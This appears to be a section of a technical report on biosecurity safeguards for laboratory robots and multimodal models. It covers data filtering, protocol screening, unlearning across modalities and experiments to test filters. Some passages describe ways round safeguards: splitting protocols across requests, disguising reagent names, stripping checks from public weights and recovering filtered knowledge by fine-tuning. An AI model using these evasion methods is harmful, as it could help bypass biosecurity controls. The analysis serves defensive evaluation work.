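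### Following, recovering and choosing

Ren and colleagues describe LabVLA's autonomy as "protocol following" only. They place it at the second of their four levels of competence (apprentice, technician, specialist and scientist). It can attempt a fixed multi-step procedure, but it does not choose experimental conditions or change the procedure in response to a measurement.

Written protocols omit details that a person or machine must fill in to follow them. For *ProtoAct*, annotators broke 22 protocols with 103 written steps into 910 robot subtasks, or almost nine per step. Language models could do much of this work. Given two annotated protocols as reference material, GPT-5.3 identified the actions in the other 20 with an F1 score of 0.95. A language model can therefore supply some of the routine know-how missing from a protocol, instead of a recording.

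Recovering from an error is harder than repeating a movement, because the error may have changed the experiment. If a robot has already poured half the water into a cup, repeating the whole movement could make the cup overflow. Before retrying a step, BioAgent checks whether the retry is still valid. If a tube is out of position, for instance, it can reposition the tube before tightening the cap again. It stops the run if it cannot continue within the protocol's requirements.

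These checks raised the rate of complete success from 54% to 66% on the shorter procedure and from 40% to 58% on the longer one. During these runs, BioAgent could use only skills it already had, so a person had to teach it any missing recovery skill beforehand.

*BioProVLA-Agent* also checks the scene before and after each step and can prompt a person to intervene. Its checker classified 62 of 75 test images correctly, so the system could still start a step too early or repeat one that had worked. Liu and colleagues leave autonomous error recovery to future work.

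General-purpose models can already make some decisions that these robots leave to people. In *Vision-Language Agents for Active Perception in Optics Laboratories*, Lopez, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) had models align an interferometer, which splits a laser beam and recombines it. The models received camera images and chose how to turn the motorised mirrors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 each brought the beams together in all ten runs, but GPT-5.6 Sol was considerably more precise.

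In a typical run, GPT-5.6 Sol moved one mirror at a time to find out which beam responded. When the beams appeared to overlap, it moved them apart and back to check. Lopez and colleagues had supplied the goal and advice on strategy, and the models chose their own actions. The team used general-purpose models accessed online, so restricting laboratory robot data would not have affected this ability.

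### Wearable cameras in the laboratory

So far, little of the training data for these laboratory systems comes from recording people at work at a bench. Ren and colleagues generated their demonstrations in a simulator, and the other teams used teleoperation. Recordings made by laboratory workers could become a much larger source.

Stanford's listing for *Multi-modal AI Laboratory Intelligence Platform for Experiment Capture, Analysis, And Automation* describes a prototype that records and interprets laboratory work as it happens. It combines sensors with extended reality, which overlays digital information on the user's view or replaces it. The platform is meant to guide the worker, detect departures from the procedure, write the experimental record and support robots that carry out the same work. Stanford presents it partly as a way to capture operational knowledge that laboratories otherwise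 pass on by manual training. The listing gives no performance figures.

People can also make such recordings with ordinary equipment. *EgoKit* (2026) provides the same recording software for phones, tablets, smart glasses and headsets, with optional wrist cameras. On headsets, it also records head position and the movement of 26 hand joints, giving robot developers a more direct measure of movement than video alone.

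Existing collections contain little laboratory work. Ego4D has 25 hours of biological experiments, about 0.7% of its 3,670 hours. *EgoTools* (2026) has about 100 hours across seven settings, one of which is research laboratories, where the footage includes professional experiments. Fu and colleagues also cite an egocentric biochemistry dataset from 2021.

But video collections of skilled work can grow quickly. For *HubEgo-100K* (2026), 12,227 people recorded 10,124 hours of their own work with head-mounted phones. Each recording has a named task and written instructions for its steps. A project on this scale in laboratories could produce far more video than FineBio's 14.5 hours.

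A wearable camera would also record improvised fixes. In a laboratory that handles dangerous material, these could include know-how that even a developer with an excellent text filter has never had to deal with. But the laboratory knows which room the camera is in and what the experiment is for, so it can exclude a project before recording starts. This is much more reliable than having a classifier recognise the project later from hand movements.

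### Skills that every protocol shares

A content filter can't easily tell laboratory procedures apart by their movements, because different procedures use many of the same ones. BioAgent's 25 skills include picking up a pipette, attaching a tip, replacing a lid and opening an incubator door. Its two procedures share 19 of these skills. For the second, Zhang and colleagues reused 17 skills from the first unchanged, revised two and added five. Liu and colleagues covered all 22 of their cell-culture protocols with 30 types of action.

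A hazardous procedure could use the same skills on different materials. In BioAgent, the choice of liquid is a setting within the skill of drawing liquid from a tube, so the movement can stay the same when the liquid changes. If only the recordings with hazardous liquids were removed from the training data, the robot could still pipette those liquids. Removing all recordings of pipetting would make it useless for most biology.

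A developer who removed laboratory data altogether would also lose much of the improvement it brings on harmless tasks. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned another model, X-VLA, on their simulated laboratory data, its average success rate on five tasks rose from 49.3% to 64.3%, and from 43.7% to 63.0% in unfamiliar conditions.

Hazard filtering still makes sense for the vision-language model on which a vision-language-action (VLA) model is built, because that base model may learn hazardous facts from web pages and figures. Filtering might prevent the robot's planning software from devising a hazardous protocol unaided, but it would not stop the robot from carrying out one that a user supplies.

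### Screening protocols and restricting access

The written protocol is usually a better guide to the purpose of the work than the movements are, so it is the better thing to check. BioAgent already has a person confirm the meaning and order of the requirements before it matches them to skills. This review is meant to make the experiment work, but the same person could also check whether the experiment should go ahead, perhaps with help from a text classifier.

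The check has to cover the whole protocol, because a single subtask such as "take 6 ml from the tube" contains little evidence of what the protocol is for. A user could also avoid detection by dividing a protocol between several requests or calling a reagent "liquid A". An operator who supplies the materials and keeps records of earlier requests would be more likely to notice this than a company that only sells the software. A laboratory that runs experiments for remote customers could both supply the materials and keep the records.

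Limiting a robot to approved tasks avoids the need to recognise every hazard. A hospital might allow its robot to run only 30 approved protocols and require a review before anyone adds another. This would work well for routine tests but badly for research, where the protocol changes often. *BioProVLA-Agent* uses a fixed list of permitted actions to keep plans within the robot's abilities. Such a list is a weaker safeguard than approving whole protocols, because harmless and hazardous protocols use the same actions.

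Access conditions could apply to both the training data and the finished model. The owner could vet users, prohibit redistribution and keep the most sensitive recordings on its own computers. Such controls are more practical for laboratory robot data than for web video, because there are still few laboratory robot datasets and each has an identifiable maker who knows what it contains. Nobody seems to have published a standard licence or screening rule for this data, so there is no evidence yet of how well these conditions would work.

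### When the data and weights are public

Conditions on access have little effect once anyone can download an equivalent. Ren and colleagues offer their simulator, laboratory data and training recipe for others to reuse. The code for *ProtoAct* and *BioProVLA-Agent* is also public, as are all the models that Ren and colleagues used for comparison in simulation. Someone with their own copy can remove a protocol check, ignore a licence and train the model on new tasks.

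Once a robot has learned one procedure, teaching it another may take little time. BioAgent's first procedure required 180 demonstrations and six hours of human participation, while its second required 54 demonstrations and just under two hours because the robot could reuse many skills. A simulator like Ren and colleagues' can also generate demonstrations of a new sequence from existing skills, so withholding recordings of that sequence may not keep a robot from learning it.

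For now, poor reliability limits how much this would help an attacker. In a separate test of BioAgent with error recovery, 33 of 80 runs failed, mostly because of misalignment, poor contact or problems with liquids. Such failures would be dangerous with hazardous material. The attacker would also need the materials, the equipment and the skill to set up the robot. Most novices in Hong and colleagues' trial learned to pipette by hand, which is probably easier than getting a robot to do it. That comparison will change if robots can reliably run long procedures unattended.

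Developers can publish robot data and still withhold recordings from laboratories that do high-risk work. If the relationship in *EgoScale* holds, removing 1% of the hours from a large collection would reduce performance by only about 1.5% of the improvement gained from doubling the collection. A robot could learn to pipette from the remaining recordings, and the high-risk laboratories' unpublished fixes and working habits would stay out of public data.

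## Testing whether visual knowledge reaches text answers

Only tests of the trained model can show what it learned from the pictures a filter left in the training data. The number of pictures removed doesn't show this. The tests need to cover cross-modal transfer, which is the use of knowledge learned in one form to answer questions asked in another. For example, a model might learn from photographs how far bread dough should rise, then explain it in answer to a written question.

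| | Asked in text | Asked with an image |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from text | The model has read that dough should double in size, and repeats this | The model has read the same rule, and applies it to a photograph of a jar |
| Learned from images | The model has seen jars of dough at each stage, and describes in words when to stop | The model has seen such jars, and recognises from a new photograph that the dough is ready |

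The lower left case matters most to a developer who already filters text. If it happens often, visual data can restore some of the knowledge that the text filter removed, even for users who never upload an image. A correct written answer could come from either kind of training data, so researchers have to control what the model is trained on rather than rely on a test score alone.

### How knowledge could cross over

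Many multimodal models process image and word vectors with the same layers. If the vector for a photograph of risen dough is similar to the vector for the words "risen dough", what the model learns about one should partly apply to the other.

A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose part of the model acts as a table of weights *M* that turns the vector for a subject into a vector for an answer. Training on a picture with vector *v* and the correct answer *a* changes the table by

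Δ*M* = η *a* *v*ᵀ

where η sets the size of the change. If a user later names the same subject in words, with vector *t*, the change adds

Δ*M* *t* = η (*v* · *t*) *a*

If both vectors have length 1, *v* · *t* is their cosine similarity. At a similarity of 0.6, the written question gets 60% of the push towards the correct answer that the picture would get, and at zero it gets none.

*Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025) discusses a broader version of this idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that as models grow, their internal representations become more alike, whether they train on text or images, because both reflect the same world. To measure the similarity, Han and colleagues take captioned pictures and find the 20 nearest neighbours of each picture in a vision model and of each caption in a language model. If five of the 20 are the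 same, the pair scores 0.25.

Knowledge learned from images can fail to transfer to text answers in several ways. The vectors for an image and its matching text may not be similar enough for the correct answer to score higher than the alternatives. The model may store what it learned in the image encoder, which does not process written questions. Training may also not have required the model to describe a detail shown in a picture, such as the angle of a blade.

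### Facts taught in one form and tested in the other

The most direct experiment, reported in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (Wen, Huang and colleagues, 2025), used 100 fictional characters, each with a name, 100 generated portraits and 100 written descriptions of their appearance. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open model from Google, to name each character from either the portraits or the descriptions, then tested it on a new portrait and a new description of each character.

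Both versions of the model learned the names almost perfectly in the form they were trained on. In a set of runs that also taught each person's favourite number, the model trained on portraits named 62% to 68% of the people from written descriptions, while the model trained on descriptions named 35% to 36% from portraits.

Some of this could be guesswork, because each character's name suits their nationality and gender. Eight nationalities and two genders make groups of about six people, so a model that recognised only the group would be right about 16% of the time. Both results are well above that. Transfer from images to text was also clearly stronger than the reverse. The simplified calculation can't explain this difference, because *v* · *t* is the same in both directions.

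Varying the portraits and descriptions improved accuracy but hardly changed the share of knowledge that transferred. Using larger models, with 12 and 27 billion parameters, hardly changed that share either. Adding captioned portraits of other fictional people helped, but adding captioned photographs of everyday scenes made little difference. If this also holds for laboratory pictures, well-captioned images of harmless laboratory work could help a model describe what it learned from poorly captioned images of hazardous work.

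Transfer was much weaker when the answer took two steps. One model learned names from portraits and, separately, which favourite number went with each name. It gave the right number for 65% of portraits but only 27% of descriptions. The model that had learned names from descriptions was right for 11% of descriptions and 5% of portraits. Explaining a procedure usually means combining several facts, so single-fact tests may overstate how much of a procedure would transfer.

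Wen and colleagues also printed a number unrelated to the task on each training portrait. The model almost never output the number when asked. But its error on the naming task was usually lower when a test portrait showed the correct number than when it showed someone else's, so the number had left a trace in the weights. An attacker could use this difference to tell correct numbers from incorrect ones with a score of about 70% after 100 rounds of training, where 50% is chance. Labels on a diagram might leave similar traces, but traces this faint are far from usable instructions.

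In all these experiments, the training data gave the answer, a name or number, as text, and the portrait only identified the person. A hazardous photograph might have the important detail only in the image, and Wen and colleagues did not test whether a model can turn such a detail into a written answer.

### Visual ability from text-only pretraining

Knowledge learned from text can also help a model with images. Han and colleagues trained language models of five sizes, from 340 million to 13 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They then connected each model to an image encoder and trained it on a million captioned images and 3.5 million instruction-following examples, about two million of which included images. Larger models and those trained on more text did better on 16 visual tests, although all had the same visual training.

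The kind of text also mattered. In another experiment, 16 three-billion-parameter models each read 30 billion tokens from a single source, such as law, medicine or computer code. The best at tasks like counting objects and judging spatial relations had read code, mathematics, academic writing, or text about art or food. Descriptions of the visible world were important, but their benefit levelled off quickly, while text that involved reasoning kept helping as its share grew. Perception depended more on the image encoder and the visual training.

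These are general abilities, and the experiments did not track whether specific facts from the text reappeared in answers about images. Still, the experiments suggest that a model could reason about an uploaded laboratory picture even if a filter had removed all such pictures from its training data, so image questions alone are a poor test of a visual filter.

### Removing a fact in one form

Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a finished model by training it further. They work differently from a filter, but researchers can use them to check whether knowledge removed in one form survives in another.

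Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, chose 250 real people, landmarks, films and other subjects that the models recognised from both names and pictures. They removed facts about these subjects from the models using either text alone or text with images, then tested each model with names and with pictures that the unlearning had not used. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, under the strongest of four methods, which lowers the probability of true statements about the subjects.

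| Facts removed using | Questions asked in | Correct before | Correct after | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 85.1% | 49.8% | 41% |
| Text | Text with an image | 82.6% | 71.0% | 14% |
| Text with images | Text | 85.1% | 62.9% | 26% |
| Text with images | Text with an image | 82.6% | 45.2% | 45% |

Removing facts using text alone had only a third as much effect on questions with images as on written questions. In one example, the model no longer gave Taylor Swift's birthplace when the question named her, but did when shown her photograph. Across all methods, removal using text was an average of 21.2 percentage points less effective on questions with images than on written ones, while removal using images was 12.2 points less effective on written questions than on those with images.

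In other studies, unlearning reduced accuracy less on written questions than on questions with images. *PULSE* (2025) reports that accuracy fell from 78.0% to 9.6% on questions with images, but only from 76.8% to 35.2% on written questions. It suggests that unlearning may have broken the link between the picture and the knowledge while leaving the knowledge partly intact.

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, found an even larger gap with RMU, a method introduced alongside the WMDP test. On one set of questions, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 88.8% to 2.5% when the questions used images, but only from 86.3% to 83.9% when they were in writing. Testing only with images would have suggested that RMU had worked almost perfectly. The gap depended heavily on the method. Another method, applied to a different model, brought both scores below 5%.

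Wen and colleagues' unlearning experiment comes closest to testing a text-only filter. They took the model that had learned names from portraits and retrained it on written descriptions paired with different names. The retraining mostly changed the model's answers to descriptions, and the model still recognised most of the portraits.

All of this is indirect evidence about filtering, because a filter prevents learning and unlearning tries to reverse it. Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*, note that models spread knowledge across shared representations, which makes it hard to remove selectively. This difficulty doesn't arise if the model never saw the material. The subjects tested also differ from weapons-relevant procedures. Six of the eight earlier unlearning benchmarks that Chew and colleagues compare cover only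 people. Their own adds landmarks and other subjects, but recognising a landmark is much simpler than learning the steps of a procedure.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the best-known test of practical laboratory knowledge that includes images. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed it to measure how well models help troubleshoot virology experiments, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material, so the test, like WMDP-Bio, measures hazardous knowledge only by proxy.

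Each question has four to ten statements, and the model must select all the correct ones and no others. Four statements give 15 possible selections and ten give 1,023, so random guessing would succeed at most about 7% of the time.

The version released in July 2026 has 279 questions, of which 172 require an image. Reflection AI tested Beam on only the other 107. Beam scored 52% on these questions, and human experts scored 21.1%. Reflection AI states that this result doesn't apply to the full test. Beam's score on all 279 questions could be anywhere from 20%, if it got every image question wrong, to 82%, if it got them all right. The company's three other tests of biological knowledge also used only text.

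Text questions can still detect knowledge learned from images, as long as the model can put it into words. But they can't test whether the model would recognise a problem in a photograph of a failed experiment. Adding the 172 image questions would test this, but the scores still wouldn't show where the model learned the answers.

Calling a test "multimodal" doesn't establish that it measures visual knowledge either. OpenAI evaluated its gpt-oss models, which it had trained only on text, on 350 virology questions from SecureBio, in what OpenAI describes as a multimodal setting. Every model scored above the average human baseline of 40%. To interpret such a score, a reader needs to know how many questions depend on a picture and whether the model received it. The developer should also ask the image questions without their images, as Deng and colleagues did with questions about video.

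### An experiment with four models

To find out where the knowledge came from, a developer needs models that differ only in their training data. The developer could train four from scratch: one with no hazard filter, one with only the text filtered, one with only the visual data filtered, and one with both filtered. Each would then answer the same questions in writing and with images.

Suppose a developer tested filters for bread-making this way, using questions with four options, so that guessing yields 25%. The scores are invented.

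| Text data | Visual data | Written questions | Questions with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Unfiltered | 70% | 68% |
| Unfiltered | Filtered | 69% | 60% |
| Filtered | Unfiltered | 41% | 52% |
| Filtered | Filtered | 29% | 31% |

With the text unfiltered, removing the pictures lowers the score on written questions by only one point, because the model can learn the same facts by reading. With the text filtered, it lowers the score by 12 points. A developer who tested the visual filter only on a model with unfiltered text would wrongly conclude that it achieved nothing. The most useful number is therefore

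*V* = *S*(text filtered) − *S*(both filtered)

where *S* is the score on written questions.

All four models should train on the same number of tokens, with similar harmless material replacing whatever the filters remove. The developer also has to decide whether to remove figures from documents that the text filter flags. Removing them along with the text, as a real filter probably would, shows what a visual filter adds in practice. Keeping them shows how much the figures could teach without the text.

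A developer can claim that a filter removed knowledge only after checking that the unfiltered model had it. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) makes this check a condition for reporting any result. In Chen and colleagues' text experiment, even the unfiltered model scored only slightly above chance, which would make a difference between four models hard to detect.

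The image questions need a further control. A model that has seen no pictures of dough might fail because it can't recognise dough, even if it has read when to stop. The developer could ask each model what a picture shows before asking what to do next, and score the two answers separately.

The number of questions matters as well. If two models each score about 40% on *n* independent questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

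1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / *n*)

The margin of error on the difference between two models' scores is 13 percentage points for the 107 text questions in the VCT and 8 points for all 279. Narrowing it to 3 points would take about 2,000 questions. Comparing the models question by question would somewhat reduce the number needed, but the VCT alone is probably too small to detect a modest effect.

Computing cost should not prevent the experiment. Training one model at the scale used in *Deep Ignorance* (6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens) takes about 2.3 × 10²² operations. At 40% of an H100's maximum speed, training four such models would take about 64,000 H100-hours, or $190,000 at $3 an hour. Training each three times, to measure chance variation in the results, would cost under $600,000.

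#### Procedures that exist only in pictures

A smaller experiment could test the point Wen and colleagues left open. Researchers could invent harmless procedures, such as new ways of folding a napkin, and show them only in photographs and video, with captions that name each fold without describing the steps. They would then train an existing model further on this material and ask it written questions about what to fold first and in which direction.

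Because the folds are new, the model could not have read about them, so if it scores higher than the same model without the training, the improvement would have to come from the pictures. The researchers could then add captions that describe some of the steps and measure how much the written answers improve. This would take much less compute than training four models from scratch, but it would not show how much a model learns from the few relevant pictures in an ordinary pretraining dataset.

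### Measuring recovery by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning might revive knowledge that doesn't show in a model's answers, so the experiment needs to end by measuring how much compute it takes to restore each filtered model to the unfiltered model's level.

A study of protein language models by the UK AI Security Institute and academic researchers is a good template for this stage. These models learn from sequences of amino acids much as other language models learn from words. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from eight million to three billion parameters, on filtered and unfiltered data. The narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, and the broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives.

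The filtering mainly affected performance on viral proteins. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein, and the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the predictions and laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement. From the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196. With all viral proteins removed from the training data, it rose by only 0.071. For other proteins, the gains were almost identical (0.232 and 0.231).

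Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, so finding no benefit in a small multimodal model would be weak evidence about a large one. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed about 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but reduced performance on viral sequences only 1.6 times as much.

Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, the most expensive recovery took 14 × 10¹⁸ to 24 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 12 to 20 H100-hours, which comes to $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. The cost rose with model size. It does not include finding the data. Most protein data is public, but suitable pictures of a hazardous procedure might be much harder to obtain. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, and they caution that their tests measure performance on viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

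The researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model only on permitted measurements from non-viral proteins. This closed 63% of its gap to the original unfiltered model in predicting viral mutations. The unfiltered model also improved with the same fine-tuning, so a gap between the two remained. Researchers testing visual filtering should likewise fine-tune every model on harmless laboratory material, to separate recovered hazardous knowledge from general improvement.

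For the four-model experiment, the developer would fine-tune the two models trained on filtered text, using the removed text in some runs and the removed pictures in others. *Words Before Pixels* (2026) varies the mix of text, images and pairs in its unlearning data, and the developer could vary the fine-tuning data in the same way. If recovery through fine-tuning on text cost $20 for the model with unfiltered pictures and $80 for the model with both filters, the pictures would have left useful knowledge in the weights, even if both models had started with the same score.

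A protein database lists the organism each sequence came from, so Maiwald and colleagues could remove nearly everything they intended to. A filter for laboratory pictures will miss far more, and even a few missed pictures might make the removed knowledge easier to recover.

### Results for and against a visual filter

The strongest evidence for filtering visual data would be a clear difference on written questions between the model with only its text filtered and the model with both text and visual data filtered. Easier recovery of the removed knowledge in the text-filtered model would also support visual filtering, particularly for developers who release their weights. A difference only on questions with images would be a weaker reason to filter, because the text-filtered model might just be better at recognising equipment.

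The results would count against using a visual filter if the two models scored equally on both kinds of question, with narrow margins of error, and the missing knowledge took equal effort to restore in each. The developer would also need to show that the experiment could have detected an effect. If the filter missed most of the relevant pictures, or the collection contained hardly any, the two models would perform alike whether or not models can learn the procedures from pictures. Adding pictures of the invented napkin folds to the collection would help to rule this out. If the model trained on unfiltered pictures could not describe even those folds, the equal scores would be more convincing.

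A visual filter might also reduce hazardous knowledge but remove too many harmless skills. Each model should therefore answer questions about ordinary laboratory work, including some about photographs of equipment and results. If the filter lowered those scores as much as the scores on hazardous questions, it would have removed laboratory knowledge in general, and the developer might do better with a narrower filter or a separate model for vetted users.

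A model that passes all these tests could still be unsafe, because users could upload hazardous pictures that supply the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues found the same problem with text. The developer should measure this separately by giving the filtered model pictures of a harmless procedure that it has never seen and asking for written instructions. The filter could be working as intended even if the model scores high, but the developer would also have to screen uploads, which works only while the weights are private.
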